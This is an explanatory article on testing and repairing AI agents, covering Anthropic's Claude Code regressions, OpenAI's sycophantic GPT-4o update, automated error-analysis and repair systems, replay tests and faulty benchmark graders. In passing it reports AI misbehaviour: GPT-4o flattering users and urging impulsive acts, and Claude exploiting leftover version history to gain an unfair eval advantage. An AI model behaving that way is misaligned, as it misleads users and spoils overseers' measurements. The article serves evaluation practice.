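Even a team of expert users with a large suite can miss serious problems. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Testing before release | What exposed the problem | Time until reversal or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce waiting | Slightly weaker results, much faster responses | Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent | 34 days |
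| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Passed code reviews, automated tests and dogfooding | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Word limits in the system prompt | No regressions in several weeks of testing | A broader set of evals showed a 3% drop | 4 days |

The evals correctly showed that lowering reasoning effort reduced quality slightly and increased speed a lot, but they couldn't show which mattered more to users. Users told Anthropic that they preferred the more intelligent setting by default and would choose a faster one for simple tasks.

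The idle-session change contained an ordinary programming bug. Claude Code should have cleared its old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead it did so on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its course. Staff who used the product internally missed the bug, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public. It also ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

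The word limits show the danger of a narrow suite. The new instruction set Claude a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. The change would presumably have passed a test for concision. The team found the loss in coding quality only when it ran more evals while removing lines from the prompt to measure their effect. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

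Anthropic says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the repairs possible. But it had begun investigating in early March and at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. A team relying on live use may therefore have the evidence for weeks before recognising it.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had an even wider range of checks in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

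Before the release, the offline evaluations (those run without users) generally looked good, including the ones that tested behaviour. The A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

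OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evals and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic, noting that testers can talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad, and that OpenAI had roughly hundreds of other signals to consider. Both views are reasonable, and choosing between them would require knowing how often OpenAI's testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, which OpenAI hasn't published. If they feel uneasy about every update, their warning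 was worth much less than it seems in hindsight.

The A/B test deserved less trust than OpenAI gave it. During training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and its A/B tests also included those ratings as a measure. The model therefore passed a test that measured, in part, the same approval it had been rewarded for winning. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

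The case gives some support to goals-first testing. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company hadn't turned that goal into a test that could stop a release. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* agrees that OpenAI should have had such a test, but questions what it would have shown. A model might pass a set of short questions about the user's poetry and still encourage a delusion over an hour of conversation.

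Error analysis might have done better, because an expert reading 100 conversations from the A/B test would have had a decent chance of noticing the flattery, even without a grader for it. OpenAI's account mentions only aggregate A/B measures, such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even if they are hard to quantify and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evals and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try an early version. The sycophancy evaluations test for a failure that users had already seen.

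### What each approach can and can't detect

A suite built from past failures won't reveal a missing ability that nobody has tried to use. If a rental company's website never mentions apartment holds, few renters will ask the agent for one, and the logs will contain almost no failures to learn from. If the team writes a test task from the company's goal of offering holds, the agent will fail it on the first day, and the team will know what it still has to build.

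Live use can reveal changes in what users do. OpenAI found that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and tests based on older conversations would have been unlikely to cover this. Live use can also provide data on what happens after the trace ends. The leasing assistant may handle a conversation perfectly and book a valid tour, but only the company's later records show whether the renter came.

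A failure-derived suite includes mistakes that would be hard to predict from a list of goals, such as the invented video tour. It also runs before release, whereas an A/B test can show that a new version is worse only after some real renters have used it.

Rare failures are especially hard to detect in totals from live use. Suppose the property company handles 2,000 conversations a month, gives half of them to a new version of the assistant, and normally books a tour in 30% of them. The two groups' booking rates will often differ by two percentage points by chance alone. A bug that loses the booking in one conversation out of 200 lowers the rate by at most half a point, so the A/B test will very probably not detect it. If the leasing manager has found one such conversation and the team can reproduce the failure, running a single task repeatedly could expose the bug the same afternoon.

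## The case for automating the path from failure log to test and fix

The property company's assistant handles 2,000 conversations a month. At 30 seconds each, the leasing manager would need almost 17 hours to read them all, so she reads about 100. A failure that affects one conversation in 200 happens about ten times a month, yet a random sample of 100 has a 60% chance of missing it. A model could read all 2,000 overnight, and its advantage grows as traces get longer.

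The other argument for automation is speed. When the company edited its prompt to improve handovers, it waited two weeks for new conversations before it could tell whether the edit had worked. A program can apply a fix, rerun the cases that failed along with some that used to pass, and discard the fix the same day if it breaks something. This would have helped Rechat's engineers, who kept causing new failures as they repaired old ones.

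To get from a failure log to a fix, somebody has to decide which outputs were bad, name the failures, work out their causes, write tests and change the agent. Researchers have tried to automate each of these steps, with more success on some than others.

### Writing the checks

Shreya Shankar's own research includes an early attempt, *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), a system that writes graders from the old versions of a team's prompt, which most teams already have. Developers who see a bad output often add an instruction against it, so their edits form an informal list of observed failures. In the paper's example, a developer asks a model to explain why a particular user should watch a film. The developer later adds instructions to limit the note to 100 words, include the film's awards, and leave out the user's race. The model may still sometimes fail to follow these instructions,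 so each could become a check.

SPADE passes every prompt edit to GPT-4, which describes the criteria the edit implies and writes a Python function for each. Some functions count words or look for a phrase, while others send a yes-or-no question to a language model. The edits can reveal criteria missing from the latest prompt, because developers sometimes delete an instruction to save money but still expect the behaviour.

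This method produces far too many checks, often more than 50 from a handful of edits. Many are duplicates and some are wrong. Given an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, for example, GPT-4 wrote a function that searched the reply for the word "unrelated". SPADE therefore keeps only some of the candidates, using about 75 outputs per product that somebody has labelled good or bad:

```
choose the fewest checks for which

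coverage            =  bad outputs that fail at least one check
                       / all bad outputs                          ≥ 0.60

false failure rate  =  good outputs that fail at least one check
                       / all good outputs                         ≤ 0.25
```

A standard solver finds the answer in about a second. The limit on false failures has to apply to the whole set of checks because their errors add up. Ten checks that each wrongly fail 3% of good outputs can together fail as many as 30%. In a product that suggests outfits, 67 checks met the 25% limit individually but together failed 88% of the good outputs.

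However, the smallest set of checks can miss failures that the examples don't contain. For a product that writes welcome emails, a single check caught every bad example, so the solver dropped all the others. A second version of SPADE tends to keep an accurate check unless another one makes it redundant. For example, a check that requires a list of at least two items makes redundant one that only requires a list. GPT-4 identifies pairs in which one check makes the other redundant, and 82% of the pairs it identified were correct.

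These are the averages over the nine products in the experiment:

| Checks kept | Share of candidates | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each one that meets the 25% limit individually | 56% | Almost 100% | 32% |
| The fewest that meet both limits | 5% | 75% | 12% |
| As above, but keeping checks that aren't redundant | 42% | 93% | 10% |

The last row is the best compromise, but its figures are probably optimistic because Shankar and colleagues chose the checks and scored them on the same labelled examples, and ChatGPT generated the inputs for six of the nine products. SPADE also covers only failures that a developer noticed and tried to fix in the prompt. If the property company stops double bookings by repairing the booking tool, the prompt's history will contain nothing about them.

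### Finding out whether an explanation is right

The trace of a failed run shows what went wrong but often not why. Suppose the leasing assistant finds a tour time that suits all three roommates and then never books it. The clashing calendars may have confused it, or it may tend to stop before the last step of any long job. A model reading the trace could make either explanation sound convincing, but the two need different tests and fixes.

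*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks such explanations by experiment. For each failure, a model writes down the mistake, the point where it happened, the condition that triggered it and the action that would have avoided it. The system builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the triggering condition but change the subject, the data or the file format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and never saved its report, a sibling might require it to query a database and save the answer. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and a judge model decides whether it has made the same mistake. The system classes an error as a habit of the agent if there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none.

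Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage of the search, 25 had too few siblings for a verdict. Only 20 of the other 94 described an error that recurred often enough to count as a habit. Another 26 described an error that recurred less often, and 48 described one that never recurred. A team that added a line to the prompt for every model-written explanation would often be correcting habits its agent doesn't have.

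An error that doesn't recur may still be real. An agent that makes a mistake in 10% of attempts has a 39% chance of not making it in nine attempts. The model that wrote the siblings may also have left out whatever caused the failure. Even so, checking whether the error recurs is a much better test of an explanation than asking another model whether the explanation sounds right.

Building the siblings was also difficult. Each one needs a working environment, a reference solution, and a checker that passes that solution but fails an agent that does nothing. In 1,451 rounds of building, 349 candidates didn't meet this standard. A model then reviewed the instructions and checkers of the rest and rejected 638 of them, more than half. The most common fault was a shortcut that would earn a pass without the intended work. In other cases, the checker didn't test the task described in the instructions,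 or it enforced a rule that wasn't in them.

Running without errors is therefore weak evidence that a model-written test is good. The builder and the reviewer were both GPT-5.6 Sol, working in separate sessions, so the reviewer may have missed some of the same faults as the builder. Huang and colleagues also had an easier start than most companies would, because they began with 14 tasks from public benchmarks that each had a checker and a known solution, which production logs lack.

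### Repairing the agent

Some systems also make the repair. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes one that retrains small language models, which companies use for narrow jobs such as sorting customer requests because they are cheap to run and fast. It starts from production traces that a person, a program or a judge model has marked pass or fail, with corrected answers for the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs the process. It groups the failures into types and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as requests with no clear answer. It then writes new inputs to confirm that each suspected weakness is real. For instance, if long messages seem to cause trouble, it takes messages that the model handled correctly and lengthens them until the model fails.

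The training data combines corrected failures with near misses, which are similar inputs that need a different answer. All the failed traces go into the evaluation set, and a sample of the passing ones goes into a separate regression set. By default, the system accepts a retrained model only if it passes 96% of the evaluation set and breaks no more than two cases in the regression set. Otherwise, the system tries again or goes back to the previous version.

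In the main case study, a small model sorted 2,999 requests from a public dataset into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. It often confused requests to change the language setting with requests for a translation. One round of retraining fixed 450 of the 453 failures and broke one of 198 cases in the regression set. The system then added 17 training examples aimed at the remaining errors, but the share of failures fixed fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it restored the earlier version. The run took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

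The paper's abstract gives this result as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but those percentages are of different sets of requests. The model originally passed 84.9% of all 2,999 requests, while 99.3% is the share of the 453 failures that it passed after retraining. The training data included corrected versions of those failures, so the model had already seen answers to many of the questions. The regression result is more informative because it indicates that the retraining did little damage. But neither result measures how well the model would sort new requests of the kind it used to confuse.

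Another experiment in the paper did use new questions. The team deliberately corrupted a log of maths problems and had Pioneer Agent discard the examples that would teach a model something false. When every method trained on correct answers, Pioneer Agent's model scored 72.2% on 572 test questions, while a model trained on the whole log, including the corrupted problems, scored about 64%. A model trained only on clean problems scored 71.2%, about six fewer correct answers than Pioneer Agent's. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from keeping bad examples out, and learning from the failures added little.

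Many companies can't retrain the model behind their agent, but they can change the harness. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automates those changes. The system runs the agent on a small batch of training tasks, then gives a coding agent the traces and access to the harness code. The coding agent looks for the root cause of the failures and writes a patch to the prompt, the tools or the control code, but it can't change the code that grades the tasks. The system then reruns the same batch and, if the score has improved, tries the patch on a separate set of development tasks.

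After each patch, successful or not, a model compares the traces from before and after the change and records which tasks the patch fixed and which it broke. The coding agent consults these notes when it builds the next version, which can combine parts of any earlier versions. At the end, the system selects the version that scored best on the development tasks.

On test tasks that the system hadn't used, the agent's pass rate rose from 53.0% to 62.0% for GAIA2, which simulates a smartphone assistant. It rose from 37.3% to 46.9% on the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, and from 40% to 50% on the 40 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. When Park and colleagues repeated the whole process for GAIA2, the pass rate rose only to 58.6%, so a single run could produce a noticeably smaller gain.

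Their results are also relevant to the choice between adding a line about video tours to the prompt and restricting the booking tool. Edits to text, such as prompts and tool descriptions, fixed about as many failures as code changes (58% against 55%) but caused about twice as many regressions (17% against 8%). When the researchers removed the system's list of patch types and let the coding agent edit freely, it wrote text edits 91.5% of the time, and the GAIA2 score was 5.1 points lower. Human developers probably also favor text edits, judging by how long Rechat's prompts became.

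An automatic fix can also do a lot of damage quickly. In one stripped-down version of AutoSaddler, the coding agent added a tool for progress messages and redirected ordinary messages to it. The share of previously passing development tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%. That version had no development-set filter to stop such patches, and it scored slightly below the unmodified agent on the test tasks. This example doesn't settle whether automatic fixes usually work on new cases, but a team that tries them should at least set aside some tasks that the system can't access.

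Both repair systems need pass and fail marks that are mostly right. Pioneer Agent can set aside an occasional wrong one. In the case study, it identified one of the three remaining failures as a weather question that the dataset had mislabelled as one about replacement cards. But most of the marks there were reliable, because a program had compared each category with a known answer. AutoSaddler used the benchmarks' own graders. The property company has no comparable check for most of its conversations. If it relied on a judge model that wrongly failed polite refusals, an automatic repair could teach the assistant to offer renters things that the building doesn't have.

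### Naming the failures

Several products now also use a model to name the failure types. Arize, for example, offers tools that turn traces directly into categories. Husain and Shankar accept a model's help with the grouping but want a person to write notes on the traces first.

Shankar's Error Discovery tool, a set of instructions for a coding agent, puts this middle position into practice. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes how it works. A person reads and annotates traces in a review app while the agent keeps the list of failure types up to date. When a new pattern appears, the agent checks the earlier records for it. The agent also uses the labels so far to choose which traces to show next. The instructions, published as skills.sh's *Error Discovery Skill*, have the agent build the review app. They also limit the tool to interactive sessions, so it isn't meant to run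 unattended.

Rechecking earlier records is probably the most useful thing the tool does. If the leasing manager realises at her fortieth conversation that the assistant never mentions the deposit, she would have to reread the other 39 or accept that her count is wrong if she had no help. The tool removes much of this work, which makes it easier for her to change her mind about what counts as a failure.

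Husain's note advises against asking a model to invent the categories, and hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), an answer on Husain's website, explains why. A model may file repeated user complaints about "lag" under "performance issues", and the team will then overlook a recurring problem with slow replies. The same answer recommends annotating 30 to 50 traces by hand before a model proposes any groups. Models can also leave a category out. Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, a student's notes on Husain and Shankar's course, recalls a lesson in which ChatGPT's first list omitted cases where the assistant should have used a tool and didn't.

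Vague categories would hurt the property company because it acts on them. A model could accurately label both double bookings and misread dates "scheduling problems", but fixing the double bookings required a change to the booking tool, and fixing the misread dates required adding today's date to the prompt.

Automated grouping can also divide failures too finely. ProbeAgent links failures that seem to have the same cause. In one test of 961 failures, simple linking put 650 in one group. Adding a rule against overly mixed groups produced 505 groups, the largest with 11 failures. The system's descriptions were fairly accurate. Two annotators who were shown 30 failures accepted 90% of the descriptions ProbeAgent had assigned to those failures and correctly rejected 83% of similar descriptions that didn't apply. But a list of 505 failure types is little use to a team that wants to count its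 failures and start with the most common.

A direct comparison would have an expert and a model sort the same traces separately, then see whose list led to better repairs. Atla, a company that builds evaluation tools, tested something close to this when it compared two methods in *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025). The first put many error notes into a single prompt and asked a model for the patterns. The second converted each note into numbers that represent its meaning, grouped notes with similar numbers, and then had a model describe each group. Atla rated the second method's categories specific 87.5% of the time, against 54.7% for the single prompt.

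This supports the complaint about vagueness and suggests that a better method can fix much of it. However, a judge model did the rating, and both sets of categories came from machines. A category can also be specific and still describe something the expert doesn't care about.

Atla's tests of the earlier step, in which a model reads the traces and writes the notes, are more useful for deciding how far to trust a model. Experts agreed with 88.5% of the places where the model flagged an error, but with only 64.3% of what it wrote about them. Like ProbeAgent's results, this suggests that models are better at finding a failure than at explaining it. They also miss many failures. A model given a whole trace at once recognised 55% of the failed runs, and 72% when it also had notes on each step.

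Human experts also have difficulty classifying errors consistently. Atla's annotators agreed closely on where the errors were, scoring 0.865 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they had to assign each error a type from a fixed list, their agreement fell to 0.094. Any list of categories drawn up in advance may have this problem.

With error rates like these, a model can still greatly reduce how much people have to read. Suppose it catches 72% of the property company's failures but also flags 5% of the good conversations. It would find about seven of the ten monthly conversations with the rare bug, along with roughly 100 in which nothing had gone wrong. The leasing manager could read all 107 in less than an hour and pick out the seven. Without that review, most of the new tests would be based on failures that never happened.

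## Whether a logged failure can become a repeatable test

A programmer who gets a bug report usually runs the program again with the same input to reproduce the failure. Suppose the property company's developers do this for the renter who asked to move her Friday tour to Saturday and ended up booked for both days. They send the assistant her original message, and this time it moves the tour correctly. It may have succeeded by chance, or something it depends on may have changed since the original conversation.

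Chawla and Koul (2026) explain in *Chronicle* why reruns of an agent often turn out differently. The model's answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness from its choice of words. The agent's tools read data that changes, so the Friday slot may be gone by the time anyone investigates. Agents also retry steps and choose between routes, so one early difference can alter everything after it.

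A team can deal with the changing data by building a resettable copy of the agent's environment. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, describes a startup whose agent repairs faults in cloud infrastructure. The practical solution was to simulate a whole cluster of servers, fill it with realistic data, reproduce past incidents and make it possible to rewind everything to a known moment, though the startup had hoped for a shortcut.

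The property company needs much less. A test copy of the bookings table that includes the Friday tour would be enough, along with a fixed date, since "two weeks from Friday" refers to a different date each week. The team has to restore both before each trial. In some internal evals, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

Outside services are harder to copy, and even a perfect copy of the data doesn't stop the model from varying.

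### Replaying part of the recorded run

Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, avoids rerunning the whole agent. A developer marks the agent's boundaries, which are the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each time a live run crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers the crossings, so the second call to the model is `agent[2]`.

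The simplest use of such a record is full replay, where every boundary returns its recorded output. The run comes out the same each time and costs nothing, but it can't test a repaired tool because the tool never runs. In cut-point replay, the developer picks some crossings to run live with new code, and Chronicle serves the rest from the record. For the double booking, the test might look like this:

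```
crossing        in the logged run                in the test
agent[1]        asks move_tour for Sat 11:00     served from the record
move_tour[1]    adds Saturday, keeps Friday      runs live, current code
agent[2]        "You're all set for Saturday!"   served from the record

check: the renter has one booking, Sat 11:00
```

The test fails with the old tool code, because both bookings remain, and passes with the repaired code. No model runs, so the results don't depend on a model's randomness. The live tool still needs a test database that starts with the Friday booking, because the record holds only the tool's inputs and outputs.

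Chronicle also counts calls. It answers the first call to a recorded boundary with the first saved output, the second call with the second, and so on. If the new code makes an extra call or drops one, the replay stops with an error, so the team knows to record a new run. Counting doesn't detect the same calls made in a different order, or variation from a source that nobody marked, such as a clock.

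Chawla and Koul tested the method on six recorded failures. In one, a customer asked to sell about $1,000 of stock, and the agent treated the figure as a number of shares and sold roughly $190,000 worth. In all six cases, the cut-point test failed on the faulty tool and passed on the repaired tool and on a version with a harmless edit. When they replaced every boundary with its recorded output, the test failed on all three versions because it never ran the code that differed between them. Full replay reproduced every run identically across 20 repetitions.

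The benchmark is very small. Each incident has only three steps, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together. They also replaced the model with a program that always gives the same reply. The 20 identical repetitions therefore show that recording and playback work, but provide no evidence about how a live model would behave.

In a further experiment on how much one recorded failure can cover, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least". The cut-point tests detected 51 of the changes. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. But no test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of them, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or led to the same decision with or without the change. A company that caps refunds after one extremely large payment should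 therefore add tasks just above and just below the cap.

Replay works best when the repair is in ordinary code. The property company fixed the invented video tours by adding a line to the prompt. A test that replayed the model's recorded reply would return the same invented tour regardless of the prompt, so the model has to run live, and the outcome can vary again. The live model may also make a tool call that isn't in the record. If it looks up next week's tours, the recorded tool will return this week's, and the call count will still be correct.

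The record of a failure is useful for testing a prompt. It can supply the exact conversation and tool results that came before the mistake, so that only the model's next step varies. The team can then run that step many times and count the failures.

### Scripting the model by hand

Developers at BMW and Amazon Web Services get a similar result without a recording. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) use mocking, an old programming technique that replaces part of a system with a stand-in that gives prearranged answers. Here the stand-in usually replaces the language model, and the developer writes its replies.

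One test is for an assistant that helps drivers. The script has the assistant greet the driver, ask permission to diagnose the car, fetch the vehicle and customer records, and report that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tyres and suggests Monday. The real model takes over from there, and the test checks the trace for whether the model looked up free appointments and booked the right one.

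They propose handling a complaint the same way. Developers would take the customer's input from the trace, write a test that scripts enough of the conversation to recreate the circumstances, confirm that the test fails, and change the agent until it passes.

Scripted tool results can cover situations that the logs don't contain. For an agent that diagnoses cloud outages, Kohl and colleagues scripted the tools' results instead of setting up accounts and breaking them in particular ways. But a developer who writes the results may tidy up the odd detail that caused the failure, such as a date in an unusual format. A recording would keep that detail, so replay is better when a full trace exists.

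Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found the causes of failures faster and wrote reproducible tests more easily. They give no figures, and they acknowledge that measuring the benefit would take a large study comparing teams with and without such tests. Once a scripted test hands over to the real model, one trial isn't enough, for the same reason as with a live cut-point.

### How many trials are enough

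Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. Its chance of passing three trials in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. A company whose customers expect the right answer every time might want to require three passes in a row. But three passes are weak evidence that a repair worked, because an agent that still fails one time in ten will pass all three 73% of the time.

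The number of runs needed to catch a fault rises quickly as the fault becomes rarer. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is 0.9 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at 29 runs.

| Share of trials with the fault | Chance that three trials all pass | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 25% | 42% | 11 |
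| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

The last column also gives the number of clean trials a team would want before concluding that it had fixed the fault. To use this column, the team has to know how often the agent failed before the repair, so it should first run the logged input several times.

A bug that appears in one conversation out of 200 could belong in any row of the table. If an unusual request triggers it, the agent may fail nearly every time on that request, and a handful of trials will be enough to reproduce the failure. If the request is ordinary and the model only occasionally gets it wrong, the team would need almost 600 trials.

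Random failures also complicate the rule that a regression suite should pass nearly 100% of the time. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks and the agent passes each of them 98% of the time. All 40 will pass in only 45% of runs, even if neither the agent nor the tasks have changed. A team that blocked a release after every failure would soon stop trusting its tests.

These calculations assume that one trial doesn't affect another. If the test machine runs out of memory and five trials fail together, the team has seen one problem rather than five.

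Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a rule for deciding whether a pass rate has really fallen. The team runs the old and new versions many times each and chooses δ, the smallest drop it cares about. With commonly used settings, the rule is:

```
fail:          a drop this large would arise by chance less than 5%
               of the time, and the observed drop is at least δ
pass:          the drop could easily be chance, and there were enough
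               trials for a 90% chance of detecting a real drop of δ
inconclusive:  anything else
```

The requirement of a minimum drop keeps a team from blocking a release over a tiny difference that happens to be statistically detectable. The third verdict is useful because a small test that finds no problem often hasn't looked hard enough. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, Bhardwaj's formula for the number of trials gives:

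```
n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1²
  = 214.1, so 215 trials of each version
```

The first bracket reflects the 5% and 90% settings, and the second reflects how much results vary at each pass rate. Halving the drop the team wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

The paper's claim of 90% detection does not account for cases where the true drop equals δ. If both are ten points, the observed drop will be less than ten about half the time, and the verdict will then usually be "inconclusive", even after 215 trials of each version. A team can avoid this by planning its trials around a ten-point drop but requiring an observed drop of only five.

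Bhardwaj also adapts sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the team wants to know whether the new version passes 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. Each failure counts about six times as heavily toward 80% as a pass does toward 90%. Twenty straight passes would end the test with a pass, and five straight failures would end it with a fail. By the paper's formulas, the test takes about 54 trials on average, although its worked example gives 52 if the agent has not got worse and 34 if it has.

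For an expensive agent, even 54 trials of every task may cost too much. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000. However, the paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, which is probably closer to the cost of a short leasing conversation.

A severe regression takes far fewer trials to detect. If a task passed all 20 trials before a change and fails all three afterwards, the probability that all three failures would fall after the change by chance is less than 1 in 1,700. A team can therefore reasonably run every task a few times and run more trials only on those that look worse. It should still check tasks individually, because a task that goes from always passing to always failing lowers the average of a 40-task suite by only 2.5 points.

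### What a code-based check should inspect

None of this arithmetic helps if the check grades runs incorrectly. For an agent that changes records, it is usually best to check the final state, because a check on the exact sequence of tool calls can fail a correct run. For example, the leasing assistant can cancel Friday before or after it books Saturday, and the result is the same for the renter.

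The check should also cover what was supposed to stay the same. SWE-bench gives each programming problem some tests that fail until the bug is fixed and others that pass both before and after the fix. The second set catches repairs that break something else. The property company could likewise check that nobody else's booking has changed, because an assistant that cleared all of Saturday to make room would otherwise pass.

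Sometimes the order of steps matters. Kohl and colleagues test that their outage agent reads a description of the system's architecture before it opens the logs, since error messages such as "access denied" look similar across many services. An agent that skipped this step and still found the right cause would fail, so the test may be stricter than necessary. The case for checking a step is stronger when the step protects someone. For example, an assistant may be required to confirm a caller's identity before changing a phone number, but the database will look the same whether or not it did.

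Arize adds that an agent can reach the right result after running risky commands or retrying until it got lucky. Code can check for forbidden commands, but someone still has to read traces to notice dangers nobody listed.

### Checks that reject correct work

Code-based checks give consistent verdicts, but they can be consistently wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected answers such as 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

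Grading errors probably account for the smaller part of that rise. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, a page on the benchmark's leaderboard, gives a score of 42.22% with the original harness, while the leaderboard's page for Claude Code lists the same model at 77.78%. Changing the harness may therefore explain about 35 of the 53 points. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's main page for the test, says its maintainers corrected a few grading errors by hand and now consider the benchmark solved. A team that looked only at the first score would have blamed the model for faults in the grader and the harness.

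A badly set threshold can even reward agents for ignoring instructions. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found tasks in one of its own benchmarks that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored worse than models that ignored it.

Faults in the test setup can also produce false improvements. Buleandra once saw a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis eval. He read the traces and found that the newer model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

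The most relevant evidence for suites built from past failures comes from SWE-bench Verified, because its graders are the tests that developers wrote when they fixed each reported bug. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The audited problems were the ones most likely to be faulty, so that figure doesn't apply to the whole set, but the problems found to be faulty make up about 16% of all 500.

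In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. For example, the developer who fixed a bug in the code checker Pylint had created a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests tried to import it by name. The problem description never mentioned that name, which made many working solutions fail immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things the description didn't include. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

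OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, more than twice as often as OpenAI's automated review did.

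OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to validate one specific change. A team that has just repaired an agent is in the same position. If the property company's developer fixes double bookings by marking the old booking "replaced", the natural test would check for that word. That test would fail a later version that deletes the old booking, even though deletion works just as well for the renter.

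A reference solution, such as the developer's own repair, won't reveal this fault because it passes the check. The team should also confirm that the check fails the logged run and accepts a couple of other good results. Most checks can run on a saved trace or a saved copy of the database, so the team can use the logged failure to test the grader even if the agent never repeats it. Language-model judges need the same testing, though their errors are harder to predict.

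### Tests that preserve a fault

A test can also encode a mistake as the correct result. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens when a language model writes tests for ordinary software. They took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, and inserted small faults that the libraries' own tests didn't catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the old code and the faulty new code, and had up to six attempts to write a test for the changed lines that ran successfully.

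The researchers ran each test on both the faulty code and the correct code. Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The rest gave the same result on both versions. In one SciPy case, the inserted fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error.

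Tests that enforce a fault can last a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues followed them through as many as 49 later code changes, after which 83% to 91% still enforced their fault. In SciPy, the developers' own tests later caught the underlying fault in 36% of cases, compared with less than 8% in the other two libraries. A developer who fixed the fault would see a test fail and might reasonably conclude that the fix was wrong.

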